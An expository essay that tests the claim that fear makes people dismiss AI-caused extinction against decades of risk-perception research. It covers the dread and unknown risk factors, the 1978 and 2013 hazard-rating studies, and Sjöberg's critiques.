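# Dread risk, the affect heuristic and whether fear makes people reject extinction from AI

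## The claim that fear makes people reject extinction from AI

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously the possibility that it will cause human extinction, meaning that AI systems people can no longer control will kill everyone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people want) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade (quoted in Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). Many other people, including AI researchers, think such figures are absurd or have never thought much about them. Those who issue the warnings often explain this with the denial claim, which is that people reject the possibility of extinction because the thought of everyone dying frightens them.

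The claim that fear makes people reject extinction from AI fits poorly with about fifty years of research on how the public judges danger. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to rate the risk of various technologies and activities, and people have tended to rate the terrifying ones, above all nuclear power, as riskier than their death tolls would suggest. On that evidence, fear should make a prospect seem riskier, whereas the denial claim is that fear makes people dismiss it. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, so whether the research counts against the denial claim depends largely on how that claim is defined.

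The debate reached a wide public only in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that industry insiders "earnestly" believe AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. Panic would be surprising if fear reliably made people reject the idea, though Axios was reporting a mood and did not measure what anyone came to believe.

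### Who makes the claim

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, argues at length that fear makes people reject the idea that AI could cause extinction. According to its *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, most people first respond to the topic with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief". They need to explain why scientists are warning of extinction, and can easily conclude that AI companies are hyping their product or that the people who worry about AI belong to a cult. PauseAI thinks people find these explanations compelling mainly because "they are comforting", while the alternative, that the danger is real, is "scary and difficult to accept". It adds that people are especially prone to denial about their own deaths.

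Two other remarks by PauseAI fit badly with this. It says that fear often sets in only after people have thought about the subject for a long time. If so, fear cannot easily cause the ridicule that comes first, unless people sense how frightened they would become and stop thinking about it. PauseAI also says that a superintelligent AI "does not hit any of our primal fears", unlike heights or animals with sharp teeth, and counts this among the reasons why people fail to act. It therefore attributes disbelief to too much fear and inaction to too little. Both explanations can be true, but anyone who holds both needs to say which people each one applies to.

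PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has discussed the same subject with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. Their evidence is mostly personal. When Ivanov told his mother about the risks, she said she wanted to believe he was wrong, and he concludes that much of the denial comes from people believing "what they want to believe". Meindertsma puts more weight on powerlessness. He thinks people resist a new idea when accepting it would oblige them to act and they can see nothing useful to do. Both men say that they are "AI doomers" and that they are more likely to notice wishful thinking in people who disagree with them.

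Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to campaign on AI, make a more academic version of the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They partly explain why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement with terror management theory, which describes how people defend themselves against reminders of death. They argue that such reminders lead people to "minimize, avoid, or reject" the information, so a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention but then be dismissed. They even suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. They also name two barriers unrelated to fear: people underestimate exponential growth, and an AI takeover resembles nothing in their own experience. Existential risk came last of six themes in their own message test, but the test cannot distinguish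 between these causes.

The most sweeping version of the claim is in an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the pseudonym A. Nobody. Readers had responded to an earlier essay, which argued that capitalism will lead to extinction through AI, with jokes, silence or a flat acknowledgement that they had read it. A. Nobody infers that people "are rejecting the emotional consequences of the logic" and not the logic itself. Under this theory, even a question about the writer's credentials would be a coping mechanism, so no response short of agreement could count against the theory. But it seems sensible for a non-expert reading a long argument about a technical subject to ask who wrote it, and some of the silent readers may just have found the essay unpersuasive and had other things to do.

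Yoshua Bengio's testimony deserves more weight because he is describing a mistake he believes he made himself. Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his part in creating modern AI, and began to warn of catastrophe in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that people tend to brush aside thoughts of catastrophe, "finding comfort in reassuring arguments rather than face the full horror". He means largely the horror of having contributed to something destructive. He made a similar point in January 2026, telling Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that people block out thoughts which "threaten who we think we are". A threat to one's self-image differs from a fear of dying, and it would explain denial among people who have built careers on AI but not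 the scepticism of a nurse or a bus driver.

Evidence, as well as psychology, changed Bengio's mind. Before 2023 he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. After seeing what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. Emotion also helped him overcome denial. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that the thought of his grandchild's future made him change course, and that the emotion was "love, not fear".

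Some people who worry about extinction explain other people's calm without blaming fear. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by a researcher with ten years in the field, gives "cultural and historical" reasons. It says that after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and took the question for science fiction when outsiders raised it. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) reverses the denial claim and argues that people feel too little fear. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing all human life within 50 years, and expects that most people would refuse it. He thinks people tolerate comparable estimates for AI because AI feels benign and the danger abstract. Wiggins writes about investment and offers no data.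 But PauseAI's explanation is that people are too frightened to believe in the risk, and his is that they are not frightened enough to care, so the two cannot both be the main explanation for the same person.

### Disbelief, avoidance and inaction

Part of the confusion comes from the word "reject", which can cover at least three reactions. The first is disbelief, where a person thinks extinction from AI is very improbable. The second is avoidance, where a person changes the subject or does not read the article. The third is inaction, where a person accepts that the danger is real and carries on as before. A person who reacts in either of the last two ways may still give extinction a high probability.

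Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is a clear case of disbelief. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030 and calls such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He is not avoiding the subject, since he also says AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

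The best evidence of avoidance comes from the people Meindertsma talks to. He reports that many of them thank him and say they would rather not go into it because it "sounds really bad to think about this too much". If anything, people who say this suspect that the news is bad, and they don't claim that the risk is low. Ivanov draws a comparison with ordinary death, which people prefer not to think about even though nobody disputes that everyone dies. He means this to support the view that people are in denial about AI, but in his example people avoid the subject out of fear and still believe that they will die.

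Meindertsma himself thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling scared. He took the danger seriously during that time but did little about it, and he now regrets his decision not to spend his time on safety work. The danger became frightening to him only after the release of GPT-4, when he deliberately pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and he cried often for about two months.

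People who make the denial claim do not consistently distinguish these reactions. Trippenbach and colleagues' phrase "minimize, avoid, or reject" covers two of them. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Futurism, complained that the most influential responses to the danger had been "denial, mockery, and resignation", but a person has to believe in a danger to be resigned to it. PauseAI distinguishes the reactions better, with separate headings for why the risk is difficult to believe and why it is difficult to act on, although it then says that the same coping mechanisms operate in both.

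The reactions can also reinforce one another. Someone who avoids every article about AI risk may go on thinking extinction is improbable because they never encounter the arguments for it. Fear would then have helped preserve their low estimate, even though they never considered and rejected those arguments. The claim that fear works in this indirect way is weaker than what most people who make the denial claim seem to intend, and it is probably easier to defend.

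### A debunking argument

When the denial claim concerns disbelief, it usually implies that the sceptics' view deserves less respect, as well as explaining why they hold it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, and then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any such planet. The reader has learned nothing new about the planet, but no longer has a reason to trust the belief. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes a famous attempt at such an argument by Sigmund Freud, who traced religious belief to wishful thinking and held that anyone who recognised this should think differently about whether God exists.

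Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, sets out the steps of a debunking argument. In his example, a woman believes some police officers are innocent of murder because she is afraid of black people. The denial claim can be put in the same form, as follows.

1. Fear influences people's belief that AI will not cause extinction.
2. A belief that fear influences in this way is insensitive to the truth, meaning that people would hold it even if AI were going to kill everyone.
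3. Someone who has good reason to accept this about a belief is no longer justified in holding it.

It would follow that sceptics who learn where their scepticism comes from should stop relying on it. They would not have to conclude that extinction is likely, because a debunking argument cannot by itself show that a belief is false, as Korman stresses. A person may be right by luck. Showing that extinction is likely would still require arguments about AI.

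The second and third steps are less secure than they look. Thurow describes a drunk, unskilled darts player who throws backwards over his shoulder without looking at the board. The player is surely justified in believing that he will miss, but he would believe it just as firmly if the dart were about to hit the bullseye, so his belief is insensitive to the truth. A sceptic about extinction may be in the same position. Anyone with good grounds for thinking an event improbable will go on thinking so until it happens, and this is not a sign of irrationality.

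Many sceptics also have reasons for rejecting extinction from AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because such a system would run into many physical limits and researchers would have several chances to intervene. These reasons may be bad, but to debunk the belief someone would have to show that fear came first and that the belief does not depend on the reasons. Thurow similarly argues that psychological explanations would undermine religious belief if nothing else produced it, but that they do not debunk most believers' views, because most believers also rely on arguments.

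Sceptics could make the same kind of debunking argument against people who worry about AI. Ivanov says he is a somewhat anxious person and therefore prone to care about dangerous things, and a sceptic could use that remark against him as easily as PauseAI uses the sceptic's comfort. Bengio seems right to ask people with strong positions on either side to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

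### The challenge from risk research

The findings about dread are relevant to the first step, a factual claim about how fear affects belief. People rate the things they dread as riskier, and few prospects are more dreadful than extinction. If dread has the same effect here, fear should make extinction from AI seem a greater risk, and the disbelief must have some other cause.

The strength of this claim depends on what a risk rating is, so four terms need definitions. A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, such as ice on a front step. Probability is the chance that the harm occurs within some period, such as a 1 in 200 chance that a visitor falls on the ice this winter. Severity is how bad the harm would be, from a bruise to a broken hip. Perceived risk is a person's own rating of how risky the hazard is, such as a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

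Two neighbours could agree that the chance of a fall on the step is 1 in 200, yet he might rate it a 2 and she a 6 because she once watched her mother break a hip on ice. Her rating also reflects how bad a fall would be and how she feels about it, so nobody could work out her probability estimate from the 6 alone. Nearly everyone would rate the severity of extinction at the maximum, so a dispute between a believer and a sceptic is mostly about probability.

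## How dread risk was defined and measured

The finding that people rate dreaded hazards as riskier comes from the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers analyse the ratings statistically. It grew out of a dispute about how much risk a society should accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer, tried to answer that question from historical data on the risks and benefits of various industries and activities. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr concluded that the public will accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. His method assumed that society had already found about the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. Baruch Fischhoff,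 Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted that assumption, and in 1978 they published a study that asked people directly.

### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The participants in the 1978 study were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, swimming, home appliances, handguns, surgery, police work and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefits of each item and others only its risks. Those who judged risk had to consider the chance of dying as a result of each item, including indirect deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations.

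Participants first ranked the 30 items from least to most risky. They then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 12 meant 20% riskier than the bottom item and a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The scores have no upper limit and no fixed unit. A score of 64 for nuclear power means roughly that people think it is 6.4 times as risky as whichever item they ranked least risky.

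All the participants then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics of risk. They rated whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, how far personal skill or care can avert the harm, and whether the risk is new or old. They also rated whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. On the ninth scale, dread, a low rating meant that people have learned to live with the risk and can think about it reasonably calmly, and a high rating meant that they have great dread for it, "on the level of a gut reaction". The wording is about people in general, so a participant could give a hazard a 7 without fearing it personally.

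The researchers chose these characteristics in advance, so the ratings describe how people see a hazard once someone has drawn their attention to its features. Slovic and his co-authors mention a survey that used open-ended questions instead. Its respondents showed no spontaneous concern for future generations, although people do use a scale for that concern when given one.

The researchers then averaged the ratings across people, giving each hazard one score for perceived risk and one for each of the nine characteristics. All later analysis compared these averages, so it had 30 data points, one per hazard, however many people took part. Averaging removes much of the noise from careless answers and from people's different habits in using a scale, but it also removes the disagreements between people.

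### How factor analysis turns nine scales into two factors

Many of the nine scales overlap. Hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to rate highly as controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a few underlying scores, called factors, that account for most of the overlap.

As an example, the table gives the average ratings of four hazards on four of the scales, where 7 means the most catastrophic, dreaded or unknown. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study and published the average for every hazard on every scale.

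| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Unknown to those exposed | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.97 | 5.28 | 3.59 | 2.47 |
| Commercial aviation | 6.00 | 4.49 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Food colouring | 2.56 | 2.06 | 5.04 | 3.23 |
| Bicycles | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.22 | 2.29 |

Across all 30 hazards, those that score higher for killing many people at once also tend to score higher for dread, with a correlation of 0.68. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two scales have no linear relation. Hazards that are less known to the people exposed also tend to be less known to science, with a correlation of 0.85. But the catastrophic and dread scales correlate only weakly with the two knowledge scales, from −0.09 to −0.27, so whether a hazard is catastrophic is a poor guide to whether it is unknown.

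The four scales therefore carry little more information than two. When two scales have a correlation of r and each is standardized to a variance of 1, a single combined score accounts for (1 + r)/2 of their total variance. That is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, for the catastrophic and dread scales, and (1 + 0.85)/2, or about 93%, for the two knowledge scales. If the weak correlations between the pairs are treated as zero, the two combined scores, which are the factors, account for (1.68 + 1.85)/4, or 88%, of the variance in all four scales.

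A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. In the example, the catastrophic and dread scales each have a loading of 0.92 (the square root of 0.84) on their shared factor. The computer calculates the loadings, but the researchers have to name each factor based on the scales that load heavily on it, and the name may fit some of those scales better than others.

With the full set of nine scales, both the 1978 study and the repeat produced two factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber give the loadings side by side:

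| Meaning of a 7 on the scale | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
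| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In most later work, dread risk is the factor on which hazards score high if people rate them as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and dreaded. Studies in the 1980s that used more rating scales added an unfair distribution of risks and benefits to these characteristics. Hazards score high on another factor, unknown risk, if people rate them as new, delayed in their effects, unobservable, and poorly understood by science and by those exposed.

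The loadings in the 1978 column only partly fit this definition. The fatality scale loaded most heavily on the dread factor, at 0.91. The dread scale loaded slightly more on the unknown factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60), and lack of control loaded almost entirely on the unknown factor. The factors' original names, "Technological Risk" and "Severity", describe these loadings better. The name "dread" fit the factor only in later studies, and even there the feeling of dread is one of several components. A hazard could score high on the dread factor largely because it kills many people at once and they cannot protect themselves.

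### The map of hazards and the place of nuclear power

Hazards can be plotted on a map by their scores on the two factors, with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. The map is best known from Slovic's article in *Science*, *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had earlier printed a version based on 18 characteristics and a much longer list of hazards. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both factors. Nerve gas, large dams, coal mining and commercial aviation score high on dread but are familiar. Microwave ovens, water chlorination and antibiotics are unknown but not dreaded, while bicycles, power mowers and recreational boats are neither.

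The higher a hazard scores on the dread axis, the riskier the public considers it, and the more people want its present risk reduced and the hazard strictly regulated. The unknown axis matters less for these judgments.

Nuclear power became the standard example because lay people and experts disagreed about it so much. When four groups ranked the 30 hazards, the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both put nuclear power first. The Active Club, a business and professional group, put it eighth, and experts put it 20th, below bicycles and swimming. But experts ranked X-rays seventh, while no lay group ranked them higher than 17th.

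*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) found that all four groups, including the experts, gave quite similar ratings on the nine characteristics, and that nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every one. But the experts' judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine. They followed estimated annual deaths so closely that the researchers thought the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The risk ratings of the League and the students could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

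The public and the experts disagreed partly about the meaning of "risk" and partly about the facts. On the facts, almost 40% of respondents thought a disastrous year for nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people. The two kinds of disagreement matter differently for the denial claim, which is about what people believe will happen.

### The study repeated in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber tested whether the earlier findings still held after 35 years. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and removed eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 42 judged benefits and 33 judged risks, while all 75 rated the nine characteristics. The researchers kept the 30 hazards and the wording as close as possible to the original. Participants earned $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes on average.

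The results mostly matched those from 1978. The ranking of hazards by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the earlier ranking. Two factors, dread and unknown risk, again emerged. Together they accounted for 84% of the variance in the nine scales, with dread accounting for 37%, up from 21%. The two factors explained 60% of the variance in perceived risk itself. Nuclear power still had an extreme profile. On the seven-point scales, it scored 2.19 for control (where 1 is uncontrollable), 5.97 for catastrophe and 5.28 for dread. No other hazard on the list scored lower for control or higher for dread.

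Yet handguns had replaced nuclear power as the highest perceived risk, with a score of 77 against 64. Smoking and fire fighting came next, at 56 each. Handguns also scored fairly high for dread, at 4.36, but people rated them as less catastrophic and far more controllable than nuclear power. Participants may simply have been judging the risk of dying, and guns kill many Americans. Fox-Glassman and Weber cite a rate of 10.4 firearm deaths per 100,000 people in 2011.

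Commercial aviation ranked second on the dread factor, slightly ahead of nuclear power on the catastrophe scale and close behind it for lack of control. Yet its perceived risk was 34, just under the average of 35 for the whole list. People apparently can regard plane crashes as dreadful, uncontrollable and deadly and still consider flying no riskier than most things. They may have known that flying is very safe, or they may have been reassured by how often they had flown without incident, but the study does not show which. A high score on the dread factor therefore makes high perceived risk more likely but does not guarantee it.

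### Why a higher unknown score went with lower risk

The two factors had opposite effects in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted an equation that predicts a hazard's perceived risk from its scores on both factors:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unknown

An average hazard scores zero on both factors, so its predicted risk is 35.3. Each additional unit of dread raises the predicted risk by about four and a half points, and each additional unit of unknown risk lowers it by the same amount. People gave their highest ratings to hazards that were dreaded and well understood.

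Extinction from AI at first seems both dreaded and unknown. If it scored 3 on each factor, the two effects would cancel and the equation would predict a risk of 34.9, about the same as for an average item on the list. The equation therefore supports dread as a reason for AI to seem especially risky, but not its being new or poorly understood.

It would be a mistake to rely on the equation that far, however, because the list contains very little that is truly unknown. On the scale for scientific knowledge, where 7 means not known, average ratings ran only from 1.86 for smoking to 3.23 for food colouring. Nuclear power, an outlier on the unknown factor in 1978, had fallen to tenth. The hazards that scored high on the factor were mostly mild ones, such as food colouring, food preservatives and contraceptives. Fatality had a loading of −0.70 on the unknown factor, so the unknown hazards in this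 list tended to be those unlikely to kill anyone. The minus sign may reflect people's belief that food colouring is harmless and handguns are not, and may be little guide to how they would respond to something both lethal and mysterious.

An older experiment suggests that ignorance matters more once something goes wrong. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 university students to imagine, for each of 30 hazards, an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning that similar or worse accidents might follow. These ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with a combination of the two. The students also judged accidents they rated as stronger warnings to be more serious, even though the number of deaths was always the same.

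The researchers had in mind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, which killed nobody immediately but led to stricter regulation and higher costs for nuclear industries around the world. People took it as a sign that the technology was not understood well enough to be under control. If they respond the same way to other dreaded and unknown hazards, such a hazard could seem only moderately risky for years and then cause widespread alarm after a small accident. This explanation fits the evidence better than a rule that unknown hazards always seem riskier, or always less risky, though it is not a finding about AI.

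### When the nine scales compete

Fox-Glassman and Weber also used multiple regression to predict perceived risk from all nine scales at once. This technique estimates how much perceived risk changes when one scale rises by a point and the other eight stay the same. Together, the nine scales explained 82% of the variance in perceived risk. Each extra point of dread added about 3 points of perceived risk and each extra point of fatality about 7, but neither effect was statistically significant, even though dread and fatality were the only two scales that had correlated significantly with perceived risk in 1978.

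The scales overlap too much for the method to separate their effects, which is a better explanation of this result than dread having no effect. Dread had a correlation of 0.75 with fatality, 0.68 with catastrophe and −0.70 with control, so it rarely varied independently of them. There were also only 30 data points for nine overlapping predictors. On their own, dread and fatality each correlated strongly with perceived risk in the 2013 data.

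Some of the effects that did reach significance are also hard to take at face value. Each extra point of controllability went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, even though lack of control is part of the dread factor, which raises perceived risk. Overlapping predictors often cause a sign to flip like this. Perceived risk was 14.4 points higher for each scale point of newness, but 17.3 points lower for each scale point by which a hazard was less known to the people exposed. Newness and lack of knowledge are both parts of the unknown factor, so a single score for unknown risk hides effects that may run in opposite directions.

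The regression weakens one version of the challenge to the claim that fear makes people reject extinction from AI. If the feeling of dread had a large effect of its own on risk ratings, independent of how deadly and uncontrollable a hazard is, it would be easier to argue that a frightening prospect must seem more probable. These data neither establish nor rule out such an effect. They support the looser claim that hazards with the whole cluster of dread characteristics tend to get higher risk ratings.

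### From averages to individual people

A pattern in averages may be much weaker among individuals. Slovic and colleagues checked this with ratings of 30 hazards from 95 lay people. Across the hazards, the correlation between average dread and average perceived risk was 0.68. For each hazard, they then tested whether the people who rated it as more dreaded also rated it as riskier. These 30 correlations averaged 0.19, and the one for nuclear power was 0.24. How dreaded a person considers nuclear power is therefore only a weak guide to how risky that person will rate it.

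The researchers regarded this as modest support for applying the theory to individuals, and offered reasons why the figures might be too low. Careless answers distort the results more when they aren't averaged out, and if nearly everyone gives nuclear power a high score for dread, the scores vary too little to correlate with much else. An earlier study of nuclear power by Gardner and colleagues had surveyed 367 people chosen for their very different views, from environmental campaigners to nuclear engineers, and found many of the same relationships. Even so, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the method's best-known critic, made the weakness of the individual results one of his main complaints. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that averages can make people's risk judgments look more consistent than they are.

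A later, much larger attempt to repeat the 1978 study was designed mainly to test whether people think that riskier things are less beneficial. It was a Registered Report, for which referees approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. Chambers (2022) recommended the plan in June 2022 in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. The plan called for about 1,000 participants, 14 of the original 30 items and four new ones about the Covid-19 pandemic. In their *Reply to decision letter reviews*, the researchers argued that the earlier studies had too few hazards to reliably detect a link between perceived risk and benefit. They added a group who would judge both, so that they could look for the link within individuals.

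*Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (Frank, 2022), a University of Hong Kong thesis, found that the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 18 items was −0.63 when different people judged the two and −0.69 when the same people judged both. Across individuals, it was −0.46 for handguns and −0.62 for Covid-19 vaccines. Frank presents this as support for the 1978 study, which is odd because that study found little systematic relationship between risk and benefit, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. The results are good evidence that people who see more risk in a thing see less benefit in it, but they don't test whether the dread and unknown factors replicate.

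*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, tested the dread and unknown factors with three surveys of the American public. Respondents rated the Covid-19 pandemic, Covid-19 vaccines, the outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox) and mpox vaccines on the usual nine characteristics, and the researchers examined which characteristics clustered together for each. For all four, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences loaded on the dread factor, and the two knowledge scales loaded on the unknown factor. But for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

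Control has therefore shifted more than any other part of the definition. It was grouped with unknown risk in 1978, with dread in 2013, and sometimes with neither in the 2026 study. Mass death, certain fatality and gut-level dread have been grouped together more consistently. Extinction would presumably score near the maximum on all three, although only surveys can show how people rate AI. Someone who believes that humans will be able to switch off or correct a dangerous AI system might still agree that extinction is as dreadful as anything could be, and their score on the dread factor alone would not show how much that belief had lowered their estimate of the risk.

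## What dread ratings leave undecided about fear and belief

The psychometric findings count against the denial claim only if a high dread score means fear, a high risk rating means a belief that harm is probable, and a pattern across hazards also holds across people. The data don't establish any of these assumptions.

### Whether a high dread score shows fear

A hazard can score high on the dread factor even when people feel little dread, meaning fear of a possible future harm. They can calmly rate the hazard as deadly and uncontrollable.

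In *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis in security studies, Griffiths (2015) tried to separate emotion from the other parts of the dread factor. The 1,838 participants, from 28 countries, answered questionnaires based on the factor, some with neutral wording and others with emotional wording. The emotional wording should have changed answers to most of the questions if the factor mainly measured emotion, but it mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and severity influenced the results much more than control or choice did. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is "primarily an unemotional measure" of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor concerned with control and choice.

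Emotional phrasing in a questionnaire may barely unsettle anyone, so the thesis cannot show that real terror wouldn't change how severe people judge a risk to be. It also covered how bad people think the consequences would be, but not how likely. The result about control may be more relevant to extinction from AI, because if emotion changes people's beliefs about control, it could also change how likely they think extinction is. The questionnaires don't show whether emotion would make it seem more or less likely.

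In *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception*, Lennart Sjöberg (2000) measured fear itself. He gave people a fear scale, found five distinct kinds of fear in their answers, and compared these with their ratings of many risks, both to themselves and to people in general. Fear was "only rather weakly related" to perceived risk. This counts equally against the view that frightened people generally see more risk and the view that they generally see less. But a weak overall relation could also arise if fear raised some people's ratings and lowered other people's.

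In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000), Sjöberg proposes that people see nuclear technology as risky partly because it strikes them as unnatural and immoral. He tested this in two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and the other about a Chernobyl-like disaster. How far people thought the technology tampered with nature predicted their risk ratings much better than the traditional dimensions, such as dread and unknown risk, did. When he put all the predictors into one equation, the traditional dimensions added little or nothing to what tampering already predicted.

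The surveys cannot show which attitude came first. Someone who already opposes nuclear power for other reasons may well agree that it is unnatural, in which case the tampering questions would partly measure the opposition they are supposed to explain. Even with tampering included, Sjöberg's factors accounted for only 28% of the differences between people's risk ratings for nuclear waste and 20% for a nuclear accident.

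In his broadest attack, *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg argues that researchers have never measured dread properly, that it has little power to explain perceived risk, and that the many successful replications are irrelevant because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. The last point is partly right. The 2013 repeat usefully showed that the ratings are stable, but no number of repeats with the same scales can show what those scales measure.

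### Whether "risky" means "probable"

Unlike the experts in the early studies, most people do not seem to use "risk" as another word for annual deaths. For *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (1996), Marris, Langford and O'Riordan interviewed 131 people in Norfolk, England, about 13 issues, including nuclear power, car driving, sunbathing and war. They asked separately how much risk each issue carries, how many people it kills every year, how many it injures, how much harm it does to things other than people, and how acceptable the current risk is.

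Across the 13 issues, average ratings of risk correlated at 0.69 with how unacceptable people found the risk and at 0.63 with harm to things other than people, but at only 0.33 with the number of deaths. Nuclear power had the highest average risk rating, but its average ratings for deaths and injuries were no higher than 2.7 on the same five-point scale. These correlations are rough because there were only 13 issues, but people in Norfolk evidently did not equate being very risky with killing many people each year.

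The founders of the psychometric paradigm had noticed something similar among the League of Women Voters and the students, who ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items. These groups also estimated how many Americans each item would kill in an average year, and they expected few deaths from nuclear power. The League's typical estimate for motor vehicles was 28,000, according to a table in *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials on the research.

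The researchers then asked how many times greater the death toll would be if the next year were disastrous. Multiplying this figure by each person's estimate for an average year gives the number of deaths they expected in a disastrous one. *Rating the Risks* reports that, for nuclear power, more than a quarter of respondents expected 100,000 deaths or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against such an accident in a given year with 100 reactors running. The difference is very large, though the comparison is not entirely fair to the public, since "prompt" deaths leave out cancers that take years to develop, and a later official review was certain that the study had understated its margins of error.

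*Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high perceived risk and its low toll in an average year. This explanation is reasonable, but it concerns how bad a disaster would be rather than how likely one is. Suppose two respondents both expect 50 deaths from nuclear power in an average year and 100,000 in a disastrous one, and both call it the riskiest item on the list. One might think a disastrous year comes once in 20 years, and the other once in 20,000. Their answers would be identical, although their probability estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

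Some evidence does concern likelihood. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Facts*, report that people opposed to nuclear power thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their own lifetime and could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions. They are the best counterexample in this literature to the claim that frightening possibilities generally produce disbelief, because they feared an accident and still thought it likely. However, they had already taken a side, and some of them may have come to dread nuclear power because they thought an accident likely.

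People can give high estimates for reasons other than fear. Slovic and his co-authors put more weight on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event to be likely if examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. When people in their studies estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, they thought that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths that two newspapers had reported from each cause, and the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other once the researchers held the true number of deaths constant. On this account, people overestimate the chance of a reactor accident because they have read about accidents and seen them in films, whether or not the idea frightens them. The same habit can make people complacent. The geographer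 Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people living on flood plains had trouble conceiving of floods that had never occurred.

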